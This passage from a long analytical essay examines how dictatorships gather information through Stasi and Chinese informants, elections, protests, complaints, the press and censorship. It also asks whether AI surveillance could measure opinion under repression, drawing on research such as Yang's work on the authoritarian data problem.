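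When the Stasi did pass on bad news, the leaders sometimes dismissed it. In 1988 two of its generals told Günter Schabowski, the party chief in Berlin, that the secret police could not control the opposition groups and that the problem needed a political solution. Schabowski told them to do their jobs properly. In the autumn of 1989 the Stasi reported that discussion forums were forming across the country. Honecker compared the reports to a West German tabloid and accused the Stasi of spreading enemy propaganda. His predecessor, Walter Ulbricht, had made much the same complaint decades earlier.

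It seems the Stasi could find out that the opposition was growing but could not explain why in terms its superiors would accept. The forums that Honecker did not want to read about were real, and the Stasi's 1983 forecast that opposition groups would multiply, which Dimitrov praises for its accuracy, was also unwelcome and correct. Glaeser therefore goes too far when he says that the Stasi gathered its data in a way that could only confirm the theory. Without knowing why the opposition was growing, a leader could still decide how many police to send, but he could not judge whether a concession would satisfy people.

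Better reports might not have saved the regime. Former officers told Glaeser that East Germany would have slid back into capitalism if the party had compromised with the dissidents, and that the only socialism possible was the one they had. If they are right, a well-informed Politburo, the party's top committee, would have had little reason to act differently. Glaeser disagrees because he thinks they wrongly assume that only two systems were possible. The collapse doesn't show who is right, because nobody tried compromising with the dissidents.

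### Grudges, rewards and sympathy

Häger's reports were fairly accurate because she was a believer and because other informants and a hidden microphone covered the same people. Many informants had more reason to mislead. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* lists government jobs, money and chances to travel abroad among the rewards they may ask for. If a reward depends on having something to report, an informant who has heard nothing is tempted to make something up. Some people inform to clear a blemish from their own record, which gives them a reason to find someone who looks worse.

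Personal grudges are a particular problem with denunciations, in which a member of the public accuses someone without having been recruited or having a handler. A denunciation costs the police almost nothing and may give them a name they would never have looked for. But the accuser may name a rival or a neighbour he dislikes. Xu cites the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas for the point that informers may target innocent people to settle private disputes. The police can find out which accusations are malicious only by investigating them, and by then the accuser may already have got what he wanted. Denunciations are also a poor measure of public discontent, because their number may rise when people quarrel more or when the police become more willing to act on them.

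Sympathy distorts reports in the opposite direction. The informants in Glaeser's study spent most of their free time with the activists, eating, drinking and listening to music with them. The Stasi knew that informants might change sides, so handlers reminded them how dangerous the activists were. Häger's handler told her that Ulrike Poppe's husband Gerd had once said that if things ever changed, they would all hang. This did not work on everyone. Aichinger said that he always volunteered to wash up or mind the children at meetings so that he would not hear anything he could betray, and Gerd Poppe confirmed it. Nagorski went home before the important discussions ended, saying that he had to get up early. Neither had to lie to his handler. A handler cannot easily spot such omissions, because an informant who avoids hearing a secret turns in the same report as one who was present when there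 was no secret to hear.

Informants could also be afraid to quit. None of those Glaeser describes broke with the Stasi, although any of them could have told someone that they were informants and claimed it was an accident. Several had few other ties left, and for most of them the handler was the only person who knew about both their ordinary life and their secret one.

The Stasi also had to watch the officers who handled its informants. In Berlin, officers in the section that dealt with the churches were frustrated that they could not close their cases, since superiors judged them by how many they closed. Some drew up plans to frame activists for theft and considered arranging accidents that might kill them. Superiors usually refused, because a death would have been a public relations disaster. After an internal investigation, the Stasi replaced the section's leadership and stopped its officers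 from working with informants. Some of the officers behind the most violent plans had also been stealing from the Protestant Church.

### Bulgaria and China

Communist Bulgaria tried to keep its informants honest by collecting the same information in several ways. Dimitrov treats this overlap as a remedy for the principal-agent problem, since leaders could compare State Security's reports with those from the party and the state news agency. The remedy works best against an informant who invents information or an office that hides it, and less well when everyone writing reports is afraid to contradict the same official belief.

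Bulgaria's State Security also had trouble recruiting informants where it most wanted them, among the country's Turkish minority. The leadership mistrusted Bulgarian Turks, few of them belonged to the Communist Party, and in the 1980s the government forced them to give up their Turkish names. State Security did have informants among them, but each measure that angered Turks made them more likely to refuse to inform. Dimitrov found similar difficulties in Tibet and Xinjiang, and the Stasi's failure to win over committed activists fits the same pattern. A network of informants is likely to be thinnest among the people a ruler has most reason to worry about.

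China's informants are much harder to count, because the government still keeps the figures secret. Dimitrov reproduces an entry on spies from a Chinese police almanac with the numbers deleted. The political scientist Minxin Pei pieced together an estimate from yearbooks in which local governments describe their achievements. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), about his book *The Sentinel State*, he estimates that the most common type of informant makes up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. Most are unpaid. The estimate excludes spies whom the police run directly.

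Pei calls the estimate rough. It also rests on officials' accounts of their own success, and they may have counted people who were informants mainly on paper, as some of the Stasi's recruits were. If the estimate is about right, China has nearly as many informants per head as East Germany had, but far fewer police. Pei calculates that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match the Stasi's ratio of officers to population. It has only about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds. The Communist Party can manage with fewer police because it has members in workplaces, villages and neighbourhoods who can recruit and watch people for it.

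Most of what these informants supply has little to do with dissidents. In the interview *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says that only about 3 percent of it falls into the most valuable category, "enemy intelligence", such as what a particular dissident or Falun Gong follower is up to. The other 97 percent concerns what is going on in society, and Pei thinks the government learns from it where trouble may be brewing. These percentages are shares of the information, so they don't show how many informants ever report anything useful.

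The spies whom the police run directly are more specialised. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10 percent of them infiltrate suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 percent watch places such as railway stations, libraries and shopping malls. The remaining half have no fixed target, and their handlers ask them from time to time what they have heard.

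Pei thinks the system's main weakness is that it watches people whom the authorities already regard as threats. By his count, two official watch lists cover slightly under 1 percent of the population, and he thinks another 1 percent could overwhelm the system. The protests against COVID restrictions in late 2022 caught Beijing by surprise. Pei partly blames the timing, a problem that better informants would not have solved. The protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions.

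### What an informant hears that a wiretap misses

After the American surveillance disclosures of 2013, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, Wolfgang Schmidt, said that such powers would have been "a dream come true" for his service. Spiekermann quotes the remark in his introduction. Schmidt's envy is understandable, since a system that records everyone's calls doesn't depend on recruiting informants, who can shirk their work.

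But the Stasi's targets knew about wiretaps. The Stasi sometimes gave dissidents telephones sooner than ordinary citizens got them, because a telephone was easier to bug than a flat. The dissidents suspected this and sent important messages by courier or in code. Records of communication are most complete for people who do not expect surveillance or do not care about it.

An informant in the room can hear what people will not put in writing, and can often tell whether they mean it. Besides who said what, the Stasi wanted regular character assessments and reports on a group's mood, including its jealousies and personality clashes. In 1984 a transcript would have shown that several women were annoyed with Bohley and Poppe, but Häger knew these women and could judge how annoyed they were. She could also ask questions, whereas an eavesdropper has to wait for a subject to come up. Even so, the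 microphone picked up Rathenow saying in private that the letter was a forgery, while Häger, despite her inside knowledge, had expected the letter to work.

An informant has to take part in the life of the group, and this changes what there is to report. The underground newsletter *Grenzfall*, which documented human rights abuses, was printed on an old press that only Rainer Dietrich, a Stasi informant, could reliably keep running. For months the Stasi could learn about the newsletter from the inside, but it was also helping to produce it. When it decided to act, it had Dietrich arrange for an issue to be printed at a church library, so that it could catch the *Grenzfall* group and the library's staff together. The officers burst in while the staff were printing their own newsletter, which was more or less legal. They also forgot to seize a vital part of the *Grenzfall* press, and the prosecutor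 refused to accept the machine as evidence. Everyone went free, and the raid brought the opposition more solidarity than it had ever seen.

The Stasi told most of its informants not to take the initiative, to avoid making the groups more radical. But activists gained authority by proposing things and carrying them out, so an obedient informant rarely became a leader. Häger argued in one of her last reports that informants should have more freedom to act.

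### Distrust as a weapon and as a cost

The anonymous letter was part of a method the Stasi called decomposition, which meant breaking up a group or undermining a person's confidence without an arrest. Informants helped by delaying tasks they had promised to do, repeatedly raising worries about security and spreading rumours about members' private lives. Another common rumour was that a member worked for the Stasi. It was believable because everyone assumed the group had an informant, so undetected informants made it easier to discredit people who had never informed.

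Informants can help a ruler even if he learns nothing from them, because people who suspect one another share less information with each other. But those people also say less in front of real informants, which makes the dictator's dilemma worse. Xu writes that people in societies full of informers hide their hostility to the regime and trust each other little, citing Lisa Blaydes, a political scientist who studies Iraq under Saddam Hussein and his Ba'th Party.

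Informing can also tie people to the regime, because an informant has betrayed friends and would have a lot to lose if the files became public. Nagorski, who had been in prison, hoped working for the Stasi would protect him from further injustice, and Pei says China's Communist Party recruits with a similar mixture of favours and fear. But the bond did not make people willing to fight for the regime. Most of the informants Glaeser studied were relieved when the Stasi dissolved and their double lives ended.

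Xu tested how much informants damage trust in an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Each student was randomly assigned to read about a campus issue in which the authorities used digital surveillance, human informants, or no surveillance. Reading about informants significantly reduced the students' trust in other people and their belief that the regime was legitimate. Digital surveillance had only a small effect on trust and no statistically significant effect on legitimacy. Both kinds of surveillance made the students less willing to speak out or protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join in. Loss of trust did not explain the effect. On this evidence, using informants creates distrust that a ruler does not need in order to deter protest.

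The students only read about surveillance, and they may have reacted more strongly to the idea of an informer than they would to a real one, whom they might not notice. They may also have hidden some of their opinions, since they answered questions about the regime just after reading that someone might be watching. If digital surveillance scared them into holding back criticism, its effect on legitimacy could be larger than measured.

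Evidence on real informants comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had far more of them in some regions than in others. Comparing these regions directly could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) therefore compares places close to each other on opposite sides of an administrative border (a border discontinuity design). These places should be much alike, except that different offices were in charge of spying on them. The paper combines this design with an instrumental variable, which uses features of the Stasi's administration to isolate differences in spying that local conditions did not cause.

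Lichter and colleagues found that, after reunification, places that had more spies had lower trust in other people and in institutions, lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), adjusted for lasting differences between counties and found fewer patents per head and larger population losses through the 1990s and 2000s. The link between trust and income is plausible, since people who are wary of strangers may hesitate to start a business or lend money. But some of the distrust may have begun after 1990, when people could read their files and learn which friends had informed on them. In that case, the study measures the combined effect of being spied on and of learning about it.

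Either way, East Germans suffered this harm after the regime had gone. A ruler who mainly wants to stay in power has little reason to consider it when deciding how many informants to recruit.

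## Why do rulers allow elections, protests and complaints?

Rulers use informants to learn about people who want to escape their notice. They can also learn from people who want to be heard, if they let them vote, demonstrate over unpaid wages, send in complaints or criticise officials in the press. People do these things only when they feel reasonably safe. Unlike an informant's report, most of these channels also inform the ruler's opponents, so he has to decide how much risk the information is worth.

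### Elections and what rulers do after a bad one

A secret ballot lets people oppose the ruler anonymously, while he learns how many voted against his party and in which districts. Even an election with no real choice can reveal discontent, because voters can spoil their ballots. Dimitrov analyses what determined the share of invalid votes in Bulgaria's 1949 elections, when the communists already ran the country.

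In the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler who loses the vote loses power, so he has no time to use the result. A real ruler whose party does badly usually stays in office and has years to respond. In *Elections, information, and policy responsiveness in autocratic regimes*, the political scientist Michael Miller (2015) compared election results with government spending across autocracies to test whether rulers do respond. After the ruling party suffered a setback at the polls, spending on education and social welfare tended to rise, and military spending tended to fall.

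Miller found no such change before elections, when a ruler who only wanted to buy votes would have spent the money. Nor did he find one in response to violent opposition, so rulers seem to have reacted to the votes rather than to trouble in general. But a recession could also explain the pattern, by costing the ruling party votes and pushing up welfare spending. Or a party that loses seats may have to bargain with a larger opposition in parliament, which would change the budget even if the ruler had known all along how people felt.

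The effect was also missing in countries rich in natural resources. Miller explains in *Why Elections in Autocratic Countries Have Upsides as Well as Imperfections* (2017) that rulers with oil money tend to ignore even worrying results because they can calm people with individual payoffs.

Miller's *Research Interests*, a summary of his work, also describes a 2013 model in which a dictator does not know what policies his citizens want, and so cannot tell how likely they are to revolt. An election lets him adjust policy to the vote, so it can be worth holding even if it makes a revolt more likely to succeed. He holds elections when his uncertainty is neither very low nor very high. If it is very low, he already knows what people want and has little to learn from a vote.

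Elections put dictators at considerable risk. Wig, Nygård and Knutsen (2017), in *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't*, examined 389 elections in 259 dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. Election years made up 22 percent of the years these regimes were in power, but half of the regimes that collapsed did so in an election year. A regime was therefore about three and a half times as likely to collapse in a year with an election as in a year without one. This could be partly because rulers in trouble call elections. Wig and colleagues tried to allow for rulers choosing the date, and still found the risk to be about five times as high in an election year as two to five years after one. They also found some less clear evidence that elections make dictatorships more stable in the long run.

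A ruler can win the official count and still lose power. In 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, called a snap election and officially won by a fairly narrow margin, but mass protests forced him to step down. Some rulers also lose the vote itself. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, a dataset on leaders who sought re-election while making their countries less democratic, records 8 defeats in 51 elections held in autocracies between 1995 and 2024.

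Elections are dangerous for rulers partly because so many people learn from them at once. Pop-Eleches and Robertson point out in *Information, Elections, and Political Change* that generals, judges and members of the ruler's own circle use the campaign and the count to decide whether to stay with him. In Serbia in 2000, key members of the elite began to desert only after the opposition presented its own tally of the votes, which exposed the regime's fraud. Pop-Eleches and Robertson expect elections to cause more upheaval where political information was scarce beforehand, as long as some news can still get through. If they are right, both a ruler and his enemies learn more from an election when he has silenced the press and banned opinion polls.

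### Small protests about money

Protesters, unlike voters, show their faces, so they need a different kind of safety. In China they have gained some safety by keeping their demands small. Peter Lorentzen, whom Dimitrov cites for the idea that protests inform the leadership, argued in 2013 that an authoritarian government can gain by tolerating, and even encouraging, small protests over narrowly economic grievances. The government learns which groups have become dangerously discontented and which local governments are misbehaving, for instance by letting an employer withhold wages or by pocketing compensation for land.

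A protest is more convincing than a grumble because it takes time and can be dangerous. A worker who stands outside a factory gate for a day and risks a beating probably cares about the wages he is demanding. But his protest may spread, or people with other grievances may join in. The government can reduce this risk by tolerating thirty workers who want their pay but not a march through several cities.

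Lorentzen supported his argument with a formal model and a close study of China. The model predicts that protests are most common where discontent is moderate. Few people have reason to protest if discontent is low, and a government has more to fear from allowing any protest if most people are angry. A rise in protests therefore does not necessarily mean that discontent has grown or that the regime is getting weaker. A ruler who only counts protests could also mistake a province where people are afraid to protest for one where they are content.

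The largest dataset of Chinese protests partly fits the argument. Göbel's *Social unrest in China* analysed 74,452 protests between June 2013 and June 2016. Most had fewer than 30 participants. More than 40 percent were about work, very few concerned civil or political rights, and none opposed the regime itself. Most took place in the days before Chinese New Year, when factories settle their accounts and migrant workers go home.

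Göbel also found that only a small and falling share of protests were over land. An earlier estimate, from unnamed Chinese researchers, put the number of protests in 2010 at 180,000 and attributed 65 percent of them to land disputes. Göbel thinks the central government may have brought the share down by discouraging local officials from seizing land, and adds that compensation had become fairer. We would expect this if leaders learn from protests and correct the officials who provoke them, but they could have learned about the seizures from complaints or police reports instead.

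"Tolerate" may overstate how leniently the authorities treat protests. Only about a third of the entries in the collection indicate how the authorities reacted, and roughly half of those, or 16 percent of all entries, mention security forces or hired men beating protesters. Witnesses are probably more likely to mention a reaction when it is violent, however. The violence can also make protests less useful for monitoring local government, because the officials whom a protest would embarrass often control the police who deal with it and have a reason to end it before anyone in Beijing hears of it.

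Göbel's data came from one man, Lu Yuyu, who searched social media full time for reports of protests, checked them and published them on a website. In June 2016 the authorities arrested Lu and his girlfriend, Li Tingyu, for "picking quarrels", and in 2017 Lu received a four-year prison sentence. The government and some passers-by can learn about discontent at a factory from a protest outside it, but Lu's website let anyone see how many such protests there were across the country. A government that wanted to learn about discontent without letting discontented citizens learn about each other might well tolerate many of the protests and still jail Lu for publicizing how many there were.

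### Complaints, and what it means when they stop

A person who complains to the state about a leaking roof or a thieving official usually gives a name and address, so the ruler learns far more detail than he would from a ballot. Complaining is fairly safe for that person because it treats the state as the proper authority to fix the problem. Complaints are also less dangerous to the ruler than elections or protests, since people can write to an official without their neighbours learning that they are angry.

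But Dimitrov argues that people complain only while they expect an answer, so a fall in complaints is a warning. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town have a grievance and 40 percent of them think it worth writing, which produces 400 letters. Conditions then get worse until 1,500 people have a grievance, but after years without replies only 20 percent still write, which produces 300 letters. An official who judged conditions by the number of letters would report an improvement.

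Complaints can also fall because the government has fixed the problem or because local officials have stopped letters from getting through. A ruler needs other evidence to tell which has happened. If complaints fall while protests rise, people have probably given up on writing. If both fall, the ruler would have to inspect what people complain about, such as shops and roofs. Dimitrov charts complaints and protests together for China from 1990 to 2006.

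People will keep sending letters only if the government solves some of the problems in them, but it may have other reasons to solve them too. In East Germany, people received answers to their petitions up to 31 percent faster before elections, and the petitions were 64 percent more likely to succeed. With no rival party to beat in these elections, the government seems to have wanted to keep people quiet at a sensitive time.

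Complaints can also change how a government responds to discontent. Dimitrov distinguishes institutions that detect opposition after it has occurred, which mostly lead to repression, from institutions that anticipate it, which mostly lead to concessions. The first kind usually appears earlier because it is less sophisticated. A police file on someone who has distributed leaflets is useful mainly for punishing him, whereas a government that receives two hundred letters about a shortage of heating fuel can deliver some before anyone turns to opposition.

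### Why a dictator might want a freer press

Journalists can uncover what officials hide, and officials who expect exposure have a reason to behave better. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) used this idea in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* to explain why some dictators allow more press freedom than others. They argue that a dictator needs information about his officials to give them incentives to do their jobs.

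An earlier version of the work, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, compares a free press with a secret service. A secret service reports only to the ruler, but it can collude with the officials it is supposed to watch, and preventing this is expensive. A free press draws on many sources, so an official would find it harder to bribe them all. However, the public reads the same articles as the ruler, which may help people coordinate against him.

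Oil gives a ruler more to lose by allowing a free press, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ruler without oil collects 100 a year in taxes when his officials are idle and 110 when a free press keeps them working, but the press gives him a 5 percent chance of losing everything. With the press, he can expect 95 percent of 110, or 104.5, so he allows it. Now suppose he also receives 200 a year from oil, whether or not his officials work. He has 300 without a free press and can expect 95 percent of 310, or 294.5, with one, so he closes the newspapers. The press still adds 10 in taxes, but the risk of losing everything now lowers his expected income by 15.5 instead of 5.5.

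The evidence fits this prediction. Egorov and colleagues compared changes in press freedom and oil wealth within countries over time, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the results. The press was less free where oil was plentiful, and the effect was especially strong in non-democracies. This result cannot show what dictators had in mind, because oil money also pays for police and friendly newspaper owners, which may make it easier to silence the press whatever a ruler thinks of its value as a monitor. Still, Miller's finding about elections also fits the prediction. Rulers with oil seem to care less about learning from the public, perhaps because they depend less on its work and taxes.

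### What Chinese censors left online

A ruler can try to keep useful public speech and remove speech that helps people organise. The best-known evidence of a government doing this is a 2013 study of Chinese censorship by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, they used software to download more than 11 million posts on 85 topics over six months, before censors could reach them, then checked periodically which were still online.

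Chinese censors normally removed 10 to 15 percent of posts on almost any topic. When the artist Ai Weiwei was arrested in April 2011, posts about him surged and the censors removed half or more of them. Posts also surged after a rumour that the one-child policy might change. Many criticised the policy, but the censors removed no more than the usual share. They did remove many posts about a rush to buy salt, which some people believed would protect them from radiation after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. The rush had nothing to do with the government. The censors were about equally likely to remove posts that could bring people together whether those posts supported the government or attacked it.

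King and his colleagues then submitted more than 1,000 posts of their own and found the same pattern. Censors heavily censored pornography at all times. They did the same to criticism of their own work, even though the system supposedly tolerated complaints.

King suggested that the government could use the criticism it left online to keep track of local officials. Social media would then serve the purpose of the free press in the model of Egorov and colleagues, with much less risk that citizens would coordinate. But the study measured what censors deleted, so it could not show what leaders read or whether they acted on it. Censors might also have left criticism alone because deleting all of it would have taken too many people. A Chinese software firm advised King's team, which had set up its own website, to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

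The 11 million posts date from 2011, before Xi Jinping became China's leader in November 2012, and later studies describe a narrower tolerance. Talgatova cites work from 2018 in which censors were more lenient towards criticism of the government's performance than towards challenges to the Communist Party's primacy, so a complaint about a bad hospital may be more likely to survive than one about one-party rule. She also describes a 2023 study of how officials selectively deleted criminal cases from a public database of court judgments. Göbel, however, cites evidence that censors had become more relaxed about press reports of protests by the time he was writing. These studies don't make clear whether the government has become stricter overall or researchers have since looked at kinds of speech it never tolerated.

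The difference affects what the government can learn. It can still find out from social media that people dislike a hospital or a local tax. But if it deletes attacks on the party itself, the party will look more popular than it is to anyone who studies only the remaining posts. The censors could report what they delete, but then the leaders would be relying on another group of officials for bad news.

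### Elections held for other reasons

Rulers may be less interested in information than this suggests. Many hold elections because foreign governments want them to. Miller found that, between 1946 and 2010, autocracies without multiparty elections were more likely to introduce them if they depended on democracies for trade or military alliances. They were also more likely to if voters were poor and inequality was high, conditions that make voters easier to control. Those conditions also make elections less informative, because a ruler learns less from voters he can control.

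Elections also help a ruler deal with his own side. Journal of Democracy's *Why Does the Kremlin Bother Holding Sham Elections?* argues that Vladimir Putin thinks even a fake election will signal to his cronies that he is still in charge. During its decades in power, Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party used elections to reward selected supporters and to impress opponents with its organisation. Egorov and Sonin add that dictators use elections to discipline bureaucrats and rearrange their coalitions. For instance, a provincial governor who cannot deliver votes may also be bad at other parts of the job.

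I think the objection is right about why many elections take place, but it does less to weaken the claim that rulers learn from them. A ruler who called an election to please a foreign donor still sees the results. Miller's evidence on spending concerns what rulers did after elections, and it would be just as strong if none of them had held elections to learn anything. The objection matters more for predicting what a ruler would do if he had a better source of information, because that source would give him no reason to cancel elections he held for other purposes.

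### If the ruler could find out in private

If a ruler could use a system to learn privately how discontented people were, where, and about what, small protests would probably lose the most value to him. Lorentzen argues that governments tolerate these protests largely for what they learn from them. A government that already knew which factories had stopped paying wages could pay the workers, or arrest them, before they protested. But the system would have to measure how strongly people felt. Thousands of people may complain about their employer in private messages, and the few who would risk a beating to protest may write nothing different from the rest.

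National elections would be harder to replace, because a private report cannot satisfy foreign governments, impress cronies or convince opponents that the ruler is popular. In Miller's 2013 model, however, a dictator who already knew what people wanted would have little reason to hold an election.

Complaints offices would probably survive too, even if the government no longer needed people's letters for information. An AI system might learn from private conversations that a district's water was dirty, but residents who complained and then got clean water would have some reason to think well of the government. The letters might also help the AI system, because people who expect an answer write down things they would otherwise keep to themselves.

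Whether a ruler would still have a reason to allow a free press depends on who would run the AI system. If it worked like a secret service, the officials in charge could collude with the people they watched, so a ruler without oil would still have a reason to let newspapers investigate officials. If he could trust the system, a free press would bring him risk and no benefit.

Chinese villagers know more about their local leaders than Beijing does. *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a government which cannot watch all its local officials does better to let villagers elect them. Elections give it more capable leaders who perform better, but it loses some control, because a leader who needs villagers' votes has no incentive to carry out unpopular orders. In the paper's model, a government that gets better at monitoring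 officials has less reason to keep the elections. If it ends them, villagers lose a way to tell Beijing about a bad leader, and the leader Beijing appoints will enforce unpopular policies that an elected one would have ignored.

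## Can AI find out what a frightened public thinks?

Votes, protests and letters reach a ruler because somebody decided to send him a message. An AI system could instead analyze what people say to one another in posts, private messages and phone calls. But fear also changes what people say to one another, and it is unclear how much such a system could learn from those who are afraid.

### The case for the ruler

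In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship collects them in one place. Harari argues that the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States partly because nobody in the twentieth century could process that much information in one place fast enough to decide well. He thinks machine learning may reverse the advantage. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and it works better with more examples. A government that ignores privacy and puts a billion people in one database should therefore get much better algorithms than one with partial records on a million.

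Harari's example is medical research, where a government could order everyone to have their DNA sequenced. But people may change what they say about the government depending on who is listening, which they can't do with their DNA, so the example doesn't show that more data would help a ruler understand opinion. Harari also imagines a method that doesn't rely on speech, in which North Koreans might have to wear bracelets that measure blood pressure and brain activity so that the state could detect anger when someone looked at a picture of Kim Jong Un. But a rise in blood pressure could also be a sign of fear, which loyal citizens may feel too.

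Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the communications it found there. By looking across billions of conversations, it could gauge public sentiment and detect pockets of disloyalty as they formed. He thinks it might even list everyone who disagrees with the government on a given issue, including people who have never shown their disagreement in words or actions. He adds that surveillance on this scale does not exist today, even in China.

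If AI could read private conversations, a ruler would learn what people say when they think nobody else is listening, but not what they keep to themselves. The dictator's dilemma would disappear only if AI could also infer disagreement that people never express.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace dispute the optimistic view of AI's value to dictators. They point out that machine learning works well in business because the software gets quick feedback on its errors. YouTube's algorithm predicts which video will keep a viewer watching, and whether the viewer stays or leaves shows if the prediction was right. Governments also need feedback on their mistakes. In a democracy, voters, opposition parties and journalists provide some of it, but a dictator has silenced most of them. His own beliefs will then influence what officials ask the software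 to look for and how they interpret the results, so the findings may simply reflect his prejudices. The Stasi had the same problem with informants, because handlers asked them only questions that fitted the party's theory of dissent.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as claims about what was plausible, and they leave much unsettled. A dictator who is wrong about why people are angry may still want to know how many are, and software could help him count them even if it reinforced his mistake.

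### From a phone call to a report on opinion

Suppose a ruler wants to know how people in one province feel about a rise in fuel prices. His system first needs data, which it might get from social media companies and telephone networks. That data already leaves out people who rarely use a phone and anything friends say to each other on a walk.

Software then turns the calls into text, which is harder when people speak in dialect. It removes advertisements and duplicates, and it also has to remove posts that the government paid for, or the ruler will mistake his own propaganda for public support. AI-written text is a growing problem at this stage. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview by the China scholar Rory Truex, Jennifer Pan says that nobody yet knows whether AI will make it cheaper for governments to sort through information, because the same models are producing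 so much more of it.

The software then has to decide which of the remaining messages are about fuel, whether the writer is annoyed, and whether he blames the filling station, the provincial government or the ruling party. Older classifiers learn to do this from thousands of messages that people have labelled by hand. An analyst can instead give a large language model a paragraph of instructions. Either may misread sarcasm, such as a message that thanks the government for another wonderful price rise.

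Finally, the system counts people rather than messages, so an angry driver who posts forty times counts only once. It gives extra weight to groups that post little, such as pensioners, and produces a summary for the ruler.

Mistakes in classification are less of a problem here than they may seem. Suppose 10 percent of people in the province criticise the price rise somewhere in their messages. The classifier catches 80 percent of these critics and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 8 percent of the population correctly and 4.5 percent by mistake, or 12.5 percent in all. If analysts have checked a sample by hand and know both error rates, they can work backwards:

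(12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.10, or 10 percent.

They still can't tell which of the flagged people are real critics, but the ruler doesn't need to know that to measure opinion.

Silence is much harder to correct for. If 20 percent of people in a northern province are angry and half of them say so, while 50 percent of people in a southern province are angry and a fifth of them say so, then 10 percent of the population expresses anger in both provinces. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would produce identical reports for the two. To tell them apart, the ruler would need to know what share of angry people in each province keep quiet, and nobody can work that out from the messages.

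The ruler could also run a truly anonymous survey in a few towns, compare the answers with the system's results there, and use the difference to correct its results elsewhere. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments already run quiet opinion polls that only officials may read. The accuracy of the correction would depend on how far people believed the survey was anonymous, and the ruler would have to repeat the survey whenever people became more or less afraid.

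### How Chinese platforms monitor speech

China has the best-documented use of AI to monitor what people write. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes how it developed. In the early days of the Chinese internet, employees of government agencies and technology firms read posts and deleted the ones they thought sensitive. By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for people to check their posts by hand, and platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin had turned to AI tools. These tools scan text, photographs and video in real time. They block some material automatically and flag more for human reviewers, who decide ambiguous cases.

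The tools also reach private messages. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese users discussed it eagerly until censors suppressed the topic. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message appeared in the desktop app but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user tested the phrase with the same result.

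This is the experience of only two users, and it shows that WeChat blocked a phrase, not that anyone recorded the joke as evidence of what the public thought of Xi. A government could use the same software to block messages and to measure opinion, but blocking makes measuring opinion harder, because a user whose joke disappears learns which subject to avoid.

A government could reduce this conflict by blocking less. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China does this by concentrating on posts that might lead to collective action, which keeps the internet useful to the central government as a source of information. The "immortality" joke doesn't fit this account well, since it was unlikely to lead to collective action. It fits better with later evidence that censors also protect the party's right to rule. The training data from such a platform would include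 many complaints about hospitals but far fewer about Xi.

### Yang's experiment with ten million posts

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people under repression change what they say, which leaves less information in the data that AI learns from. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. More repression should then make AI worse at helping the ruler to repress.

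Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* how Yang tested the argument on censorship in China. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. This let him approximate the methods that real Chinese censors use.

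He found that AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased. Accuracy fell further during political crises, when a censor most needs it. An abstract of the work, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), attributes this to people revealing their true preferences in a crisis. Suppose that for ten years almost nobody on a platform has called for the country's leader to resign. The software has learned to spot rude remarks about local officials from thousands of examples, but it has had hardly any examples of a demand for resignation. Then a scandal breaks, and within hours many people are making that demand in words that weren't in the software's training data, so it lets many of their posts through.

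Yang then tried to fix the problem with more data, but according to Farrell, adding posts from the same censored source barely helped. This is a problem for Harari's argument, which depends on the advantage of having a billion people in one database. If they all avoid the same subjects, adding more people mainly adds more examples of what they are willing to say.

Posts from Chinese-language users of Twitter, which the Chinese government did not censor, helped much more. With these in its training data, the software could recognise the kinds of criticism that people on Weibo had been too careful to make. Free countries supplied the examples that censorship had removed in China. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how data from democracies improve repressive AI, while propaganda and censorship influence AI in democracies.

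Law expects less from foreign data. He argues that political talk on Twitter often differs sharply from the coded language of Weibo and WeChat, and that in academic simulations the foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result if Twitter posts improve the software considerably but still leave it worse than it would be without repression. Law still sees some benefit to the censors, so he advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly and avoid homophones and wordplay, to keep from teaching the censors their code.

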